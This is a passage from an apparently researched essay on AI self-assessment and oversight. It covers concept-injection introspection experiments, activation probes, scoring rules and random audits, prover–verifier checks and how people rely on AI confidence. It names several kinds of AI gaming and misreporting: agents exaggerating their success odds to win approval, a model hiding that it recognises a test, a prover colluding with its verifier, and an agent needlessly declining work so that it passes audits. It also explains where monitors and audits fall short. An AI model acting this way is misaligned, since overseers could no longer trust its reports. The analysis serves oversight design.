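These experiments look only at what a model writes and don't change its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a method that changes them directly, which Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised in 2025. To represent a concept such as "all capitals", Lindsey records the model's activations on text in capitals and subtracts its activations on a comparison text. Lindsey then adds the difference to the model's activations while it reads a prompt. The prompt explains that a researcher may inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one and, if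 so, what it is about. In control trials, Lindsey injects nothing.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 control trials. The true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, so the detections were not lucky guesses.

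Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness:

- The report is accurate.
- It would change if the internal state changed.
- The model does not infer it from its own earlier output.
- It comes from an internal representation of the state itself, and not just an urge to say a certain word.

Injection meets the second criterion by design. The third matters because a model pushed towards "bread" might notice that it keeps writing about bread and infer the injected concept from that. In Lindsey's example, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before it had written anything that could reveal the concept. The fourth criterion is the hardest to establish. A model asked what it is thinking about might begin "I am thinking about" and then produce the injected word without recognising anything unusual. Asking whether it detects an injected thought makes this less likely, because the model must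 first answer "yes", which is not the injected word. But Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence on the fourth criterion.

Another experiment is closer to an agent reviewing its own work. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations when judging whether it meant to write something.

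Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that nothing like injection happens in ordinary use. The models also added details that may be invented, such as describing a thought as unusually intense. Detecting an injected concept is very different from detecting that an answer is wrong.

How often a model reports an injected concept depends heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that a concept had been injected into its earlier context, even though its layers carried a clear signal of the injection that weakened near the output. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no internal signal.

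### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation. A report shows privileged access if it depends on features of the model's internal state that nobody could recover from the input alone. In second-order computation, the model represents one of its own computations and works on that representation. Privileged access isn't enough because everything a model does uses its internal states. For example, a model uses its activations to label a film review "positive", but nobody calls that introspection.

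A later study re-examined two kinds of experiment. In the first, which its inventors compare to biofeedback, researchers choose a direction in a model's activations and label sentences by how far their activations lie along it. They then show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Earlier groups took success as a sign that the model monitors its activations. But if the direction happens to separate cheerful sentences from gloomy ones, the model could label new sentences by their tone, as any reader could.

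Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the models could no longer infer them from a sentence's meaning, the models' performance fell close to chance. This is strong evidence that the original results did not require privileged access, though a better version of the test might require it.

The other experiment was concept injection. Singh and colleagues suspected that models were detecting something odd without detecting that their activations had changed. They therefore added a condition that left the activations unchanged but included a sentence in the prompt telling the model it was obsessed with the concept.

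Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections when they could choose only between "injected thought" and "nothing". They also often labeled altered prompts as injected thoughts, but neither option correctly described those prompts. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, a manipulated prompt. Llama performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but also failed with three.

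The failure shows that the models can't reliably identify the source of a disturbance. They might still be able to read its content, and Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could do one without the other. Even a model that passed their test might be using only a simple detector for unusually large activations. The researchers conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't claim that models lack it.

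It is also uncertain whether Claude would fail, because researchers outside Anthropic cannot alter its activations. In a separate test by Lindsey, Claude models could copy a sentence while naming a concept injected over the same words. They can therefore distinguish text from an injection to some extent, but Lindsey did not ask them which of the two had caused an anomaly.

### Replies and reanalysis

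A simpler explanation is that injection disturbs a model so much that it becomes more likely to answer "yes" to anything. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by checking whether injection also raises the probability of "yes" on unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

Kulveit's results answer part of this objection. A random disturbance could make a model say "yes", but it would not help the model identify which concept the researchers had injected. With nine possible concepts, the Qwen model's answers contained 0.61 bits of information about the right one, and 1.05 bits with the informative prompt. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give 3.17 bits, so the model did better than chance but was far from reliable. Singh and colleagues cite work by Lederman and Mahowald in which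 models detected an anomaly but often guessed a common word such as "apple" when asked what it was.

According to Singh and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection of injections in Gemma-3-27B to a network of components that respond to anomalies. A small adjustment to the model increased its reports of injection by about 75% but left most of its computation unchanged. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from how readily they report a signal. The mechanism is compatible with either introspection or ordinary anomaly detection.

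*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark, Introspect-Bench, and reports that leading models have privileged access to how they choose their outputs, although the ability does not transfer easily between tasks.

The broadest reanalysis, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), is more sceptical. Shiller repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models, tested explanations that do not involve introspection, and examined how a model's habit of denying that it has mental states affects its answers. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other factors explain much of the apparent introspection. Shiller adds that outsiders cannot directly test the most plausible candidates for introspection, which belong to the leading companies, and that researchers with access should now have to show that their models are different.

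That seems a fair way to assign the burden of proof. The open-model results weaken Lindsey's interpretation but don't refute it, since Claude may work differently. Anthropic could help settle the matter by running Singh and colleagues' three-option test on Claude, or by letting an outside evaluator run it.

### Probes that read only the question

A supervisor with access to a model's activations can also bypass its reports. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using its activations after it had read the question and before it wrote anything. Unlike the probes in the previous section, these leave the model unchanged. Training one takes three steps:

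1. Have the model answer a set of questions, and grade the answers.
2. Record the model's activations for each question just before it starts its answer.
3. Find weights for the numbers in the activations so that their weighted sum is high for questions the model got right and low for those it got wrong.

For a new question, the probe calculates the same sum, which takes very little extra computing. The researchers tested models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters from three families. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions. They did better than the models' stated confidence and better than predictors that had no access to the activations.

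The advantage over those outside predictors suggests that activations contain useful information that is hard to get from the text alone, but a stronger outside predictor might find it too. A stricter test, based on Binder and colleagues' method, would be to train a probe on a different model's activations and see whether it predicted the first model's errors equally well.

Transfer between sets of factual questions doesn't guarantee transfer to other kinds of task. When trained only on trivia, Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) was much worse at ranking school mathematics problems, probably in part because success in mathematics depends on steps the model has not yet taken.

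Probes may sometimes identify a correct answer that the model does not give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model on every benchmark, and the second often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. A supervisor could treat disagreement between the two probes as a sign of a possible error. However, the researchers trained the first probe on correct answers from each benchmark, so it may have learned patterns that the model never used.

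Other tools turn activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description must contain much of the same information. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Behavioural tests would miss these cases. They matter for self-assessment because a model that recognises a test might report its confidence differently in real use. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

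### Useful self-assessment without introspection

A supervisor can test whether a model's self-assessments are useful without deciding whether the model introspects. They would train an outside predictor on the model's past results, then add the model's own forecast as an input and see whether predictions for new tasks improve. If they do, the forecast contains information the predictor lacked, whether from introspection or from a better reading of the task. If they don't, the supervisor can rely on the outside predictor alone. Where the model's activations are available, the supervisor can test a probe the same way.

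The models trained by Yax and colleagues could estimate, before answering, how concentrated their answers would be. Someone who sees only the question lacks this information, but someone who can run the model many times can measure it. The model's estimate is useful mainly because it avoids those repeated runs. It would be useful even if the computation behind it were not second-order, so the philosophical question may matter little here.

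## Relying on self-assessment in oversight

A system's forecast of its own performance that improves a supervisor's predictions in a test can become less useful once the supervisor acts on it, because the system may then gain or lose depending on what it reports.

Suppose a company approves an agent's tasks only when the agent reports at least an 80% chance of success. In training, approved tasks earn the correctness-and-Brier reward described earlier, and declined tasks earn 0. If the agent's true chance is 60% and it reports this honestly, the company declines the task and the agent earns 0. If it reports 80%, it earns 0.96 when it succeeds and loses 0.64 when it fails, for an average of 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.32. Exaggerating raises its average reward whenever the true chance is between 40% and 80%, so the company could end up approving tasks with little more than a 40% chance of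 success.

If a correct answer earned no point, an agent would instead have an incentive to understate its chance of success. On an easy task with a 90% chance, it would lose an average of 0.09 by reporting 90% and nothing by reporting 70%, because the task would then be declined.

### Scoring forecasts that affect a decision

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in settings where an expert advises a decision-maker. Only the chosen action produces a result, so nobody can score the expert's forecasts for the other actions. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with first formalising the problem in 2010.

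In one example, a manager must hire one of two developers and pays experts for improving the current forecasts, which give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for B was already right. The expert does better by pretending that B is incompetent and pushing the forecast for B below 70%. The manager then hires A and pays the expert for improving the forecast for A.

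Chen and colleagues proved that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest only if the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The decision-maker then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. If an action had a 5% chance, the score is multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets how rarely that action is chosen.

The company could apply this by running a random 5% of declined tasks in a sandbox, a closed copy of its software where failures do no harm, and holding back a random 5% of approved ones. The agent with a 60% chance of success then earns an average of 0.36 by being honest and 0.32 by reporting 80%. But a declined task that the agent honestly rated at 60% would earn 16.8 if it succeeded in the sandbox and lose 7.2 if it failed. At a 1% chance of a sandbox run, both figures would be five times larger, and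 Chen and colleagues show that the possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Such rare, large rewards would make training very noisy.

The company can use a simpler design if sandbox runs take few resources. It can randomly choose which tasks to score before the agent reports anything, run those tasks in the sandbox, and base the reward only on them. The agent's report then can't affect whether a task counts, so the company doesn't need to multiply the scores. This works only for tasks that the company can copy realistically, which excludes negotiating with a customer, and only if the agent behaves the same way in the copy.

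These remedies assume that the forecaster cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for experts who also want a particular decision. Any such rule has to offset what the expert gains from the decision, so the designer needs a rough estimate of that gain. This is hard to estimate for a consultant and probably harder for a model trained on many objectives at once.

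Competition between forecasters is another remedy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers two or more forecasters in a zero-sum contest, where one gains only what the others lose. The decision-maker takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any of them. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker picks the best action without choosing at random. This works only if the forecasters really compete and know enough. A contest between Kaddour and colleagues' three models would not have corrected the mistakes the models shared.

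### Giving the system a stake in the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume a decision-maker who always follows the expert's recommendation and cannot promise to act at random. Paying such an expert only for accurate forecasts can reward it for recommending a bad action whose outcome is easy to predict. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, and another action is certain to end badly. Under a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest forecast earns 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one.

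A mathematical proof shows that a rule which never rewards bad advice can give an expert a strict incentive to reveal only which available action is best and how much benefit to expect from it. Every such rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If each additional share costs more than the last, the expert buys until the price reaches what the expert expects a share to be worth, which reveals the expected benefit.

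Under the correctness-and-Brier reward, an agent that reports a probability q in effect buys 2q shares for a total price of q², and each share pays 1 if the task succeeds. An agent that believes and reports 60% buys 1.2 shares for 0.36 and expects them to pay 0.72, a gain of 0.36.

The fault in the approval example is therefore the zero for declined tasks. A threshold of 80% means that the company values declining a task as much as an 80% chance of success, but the training treats declining as no better than certain failure. Under the share scheme, a declined task would earn 0.64, the same as an honest report of 80%:

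| True chance of success | Average reward for reporting 80% | Honest report, declined tasks earn 0 | Honest report, declined tasks earn 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.16 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

With this change, the agent never gains by exaggerating. The right payment is the square of the threshold, so the company has to adjust the payment whenever it changes the threshold. The agent also has no reason to distinguish a 10% chance from a 70% one, because both lead to the same payment.

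Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof implies a more serious limit. If a failed task could mean either a wasted hour or a deleted database, the shares reward an honest estimate of the average benefit, but they can't also reward an honest estimate of the chance of deletion. A supervisor who cares mostly about the worst outcomes needs another way to find out about them.

This describes an ideal agent that maximises its expected reward, and real training is less exact. The earlier training experiments had no approval rule, so they do not show how quickly a model would learn to exaggerate under one.

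### What a random audit can establish

Whatever the incentives, a supervisor can check approved tasks at random and count the failures. If 1% of approved tasks fail, the chance that 300 random checks find no failure is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. No failures in 300 checks therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit rises to about 1.6% with one failure and about 2.6% with three.

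| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Checks needed if none finds a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The auditor should pick the tasks after the agent has finished them, so that the agent can't take more care over the ones that will be checked. The audit's result applies only to that mix of tasks and that version of the system. It also doesn't cover the tasks the agent declined, so an agent that needlessly turns down half its work could pass easily.

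The calculation holds only if the checker recognises every failure. If the checker misses half of them, 300 clean checks show only that the failure rate is below about 2%.

Random audits usually miss rare but severe failures. If one task in 10,000 deletes a customer's data, an audit of 300 tasks has a 3% chance of including such a task. A supervisor can instead review every task that could cause such damage, or withhold the permissions that would make the damage possible. Stress tests for known dangers also help.

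A random sample can miss even failures that are common within one kind of task. Suppose 5% of the approved tasks involve moving a database. A random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of these, and if all 15 are fine, the failure rate for database moves could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs to check 299 database moves and find no failures. Ten kinds of task would need about 3,000 checks, or more than 5,000 if the auditor wants 95% confidence that all ten rates are below 1%.

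Changing the model or its prompt restarts the count, because the old audit tested a different system. In Salem and colleagues' study, a change of prompt nearly tripled the error rate among released answers. Repeated audits also make it easier to pass by luck. If a developer submits ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show no failures in an audit of 300 cases. An auditor can guard against this by also counting the failed attempts.

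### Checks by a second model

Human checking is slow, so developers also use models to check each other. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested a method based on interactive proofs, in which a sceptical verifier questions a more capable prover. The prover picks an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim. If challenged, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer. An answer counts as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

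They compared this with other methods on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In each row below, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions:

| Check | Answers marked reliable | Accuracy of those | Accuracy of the rest | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet plays both parts | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 verifies | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | About 3 |
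| Haiku verifies and must challenge at least once | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | About 6 |
| Eight separate answers all agree | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 8 |

A separate Haiku verifier was much better than Sonnet at picking out answers to withhold, even though Haiku is the smaller model. But asking Sonnet eight times gave the most accurate set of reliable answers, so the verifier's main advantage is that it needs fewer calls.

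The two methods caught different mistakes. On 12 questions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times, and the stricter verifier withheld eight of those answers. Both methods marked the answer reliable on 54% of questions, and 96.3% of those answers were right. Using both methods partly addresses the weakness of output consistency described earlier.

Accuracy was again high on average but low in one subgroup. When a smaller Gemini model checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, 97.3% of those it accepted were correct. All the errors were in biology, where the published figures imply that only 10 of 13 accepted answers were correct.

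When a verifier knows too little, the answers it accepts can be less accurate than the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection, the answers Haiku accepted from Sonnet were right 15.2% of the time, and the rest 22.3%. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. But with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, accepted answers were right 59% of the time, and the rest 31%.

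Detecting the collapse of this gap seems to require an answer key, although it has been described as a warning that needs none. The gap is the difference between two accuracy figures, and calculating either requires knowing which answers are right. A supervisor therefore still has to grade a sample of answers before trusting the verifier on a new subject.

The method also assumes an honest prover. Sedoc and colleagues state that a prover could defeat it by arguing strategically or colluding with the verifier. The bug-finding reviews described earlier have a related weakness, since the reviewer used the same model as the agent and may have shared its blind spots. Software tests don't depend on persuasion, but they catch only the faults their writers anticipated.

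### How people respond to a system's confidence

Even an accurate self-assessment helps only if the person reading it responds sensibly. Many users never see a probability and have to judge an answer from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence people had after reading them. People who read the models' usual explanations were less well calibrated than the models and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Users tended to overestimate how reliable the models were (UC Irvine, 2025).

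The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure". Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested, though people's confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the models'. Some of the information a supervisor needs is therefore present in the model but missing from its wording.

Cautious wording does not always help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments. In one, hedging made people accept fewer answers, but the people were no more accurate. In another, by Zhang and colleagues, people sensibly relied more on recommendations with high confidence scores, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. As the theory of hand-overs implies, a warning helps only if the person can do better than the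 system on that task.

A record of past performance may be more useful than a general warning. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had done on earlier, similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Auditors can provide this kind of record when they report results by type of task.

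*Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"* (Welsch, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 917 people solved 12 planning problems with an AI assistant. Some saw a card describing the assistant's reliability on each task, and others saw contrasting replies. Both aids reduced overconfidence and made people better at estimating performance. But the experiment did not establish that people solved the problems better or that, on average, they became better at distinguishing right from wrong solutions to the same problem. The aids may mostly have taught people which problems were hard.

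The person who receives a task may also become less willing to say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked difficult questions and the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Participants with access to the advice almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as participants without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors helped, but people still declined far less often than without AI.

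Expertise may offer some protection against misleading AI advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), such advice cut performance from 51% to 34% among non-experts on an art task and from 51% to 44% among professionals on a dermatology task. The two groups did different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. When the AI's quality dropped partway through a third task, performance fell sharply and then only partly recovered.

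Giving human checkers an AI assistant has similar risks. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged whether an AI's outputs were acceptable. Their overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and either 61.7% or 64.5% with it, depending on which of two assistants they used. But in the cases the AI got wrong, help cut the share of errors people caught from 36.7% to 20.6%. A company that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the assistants made little difference.

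Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make oversight difficult and weaken the skills it requires. This is a position paper, but the experiments above support part of its argument. Those experiments cover single sessions, so they provide little evidence about whether skills decline over months of use.

### Field records of agents that stop to ask

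Most of this evidence comes from experiments. The best public record of agents asking for help in ordinary use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its coding agent, Claude Code, and other agents built on its models. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it.

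Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, while warning that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The reasons for stopping suggest a narrower interpretation:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
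| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops concern what the user wants or what the agent has permission to do. None of the listed reasons is the agent's doubt about its own ability. An agent could ask all these questions at sensible times and still overestimate its chance of writing correct code, as the agents in the forecasting experiments did.

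Users also changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

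Usage logs record the questions an agent asked, but not the ones it should have asked. To judge whether an agent stops at the right times, a researcher needs to know how often it stopped and how often it carried on, both when it needed help and when it didn't. Claude Code's logs show how often it stopped, but not whether it would have succeeded without asking or whether the work it finished alone was correct. If an agent starts asking fewer questions, it could have become more capable or more reckless.

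The records have other gaps. Claude itself classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them. For agents built by other companies, Anthropic sees individual actions but not the full task, and often can't tell a test from real work. It also can't see whether a person later reviewed the results. Someone could fill the most important gap by grading a random sample of sessions where the agent never asked, and by using a sandbox to rerun some sessions where it did ask, without answering its question.

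Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is roughly right, a supervisor could help prevent rare, severe failures by requiring approval for every irreversible action, however confident the agent is. This would interrupt about one action in 125.

### Self-assessment alongside outside measurement

Overseers have good reason to ignore self-assessment altogether. A random audit measures the failure rate without relying on the system's own reports, and an outside predictor trained on the results is not rewarded for exaggerating the system's competence. Stated confidence is often a poor guide to errors, and it gives a system a way to influence its own supervision. A confident answer can also mislead people even when they are told to check it.

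But outside measurement is slow and describes averages. It helps little on the first task of a new kind, when there are no past results. It may also miss trouble in a single run, even when the agent has already seen the error messages. Signals from different sources tend to miss different failures, as the verifier and the repeated answers did.

A sensible compromise is to let a self-assessment increase scrutiny but never reduce it. A person reviews every task on which the system reports low confidence, and the rest get the same random checks as before. Suppose an agent fails 100 of 1,000 tasks and reports low confidence on 150, including 60 of the failures. A supervisor who reviews those 150 and a random fifth of the rest will find about 68 failures in 320 reviews, compared with about 32 if all 320 were chosen at random.

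If the agent learns to report high confidence on every task, the supervisor loses this advantage but can still check tasks at random. Checking a fifth of 1,000 tasks would find about 20 failures. The exaggeration would also be fairly easy to notice, because the agent would stop reporting low confidence and the failure rate among tasks it reported high confidence on would rise from about 5% to 10%.

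The drawback is that the supervisor never gets to check less when the system is confident. To do so, the supervisor would first need to audit the confident tasks, separately for each type of task and for the current version of the system. An audit takes about 300 checks per type, so it is worthwhile only for work that the system does often and that changes slowly.
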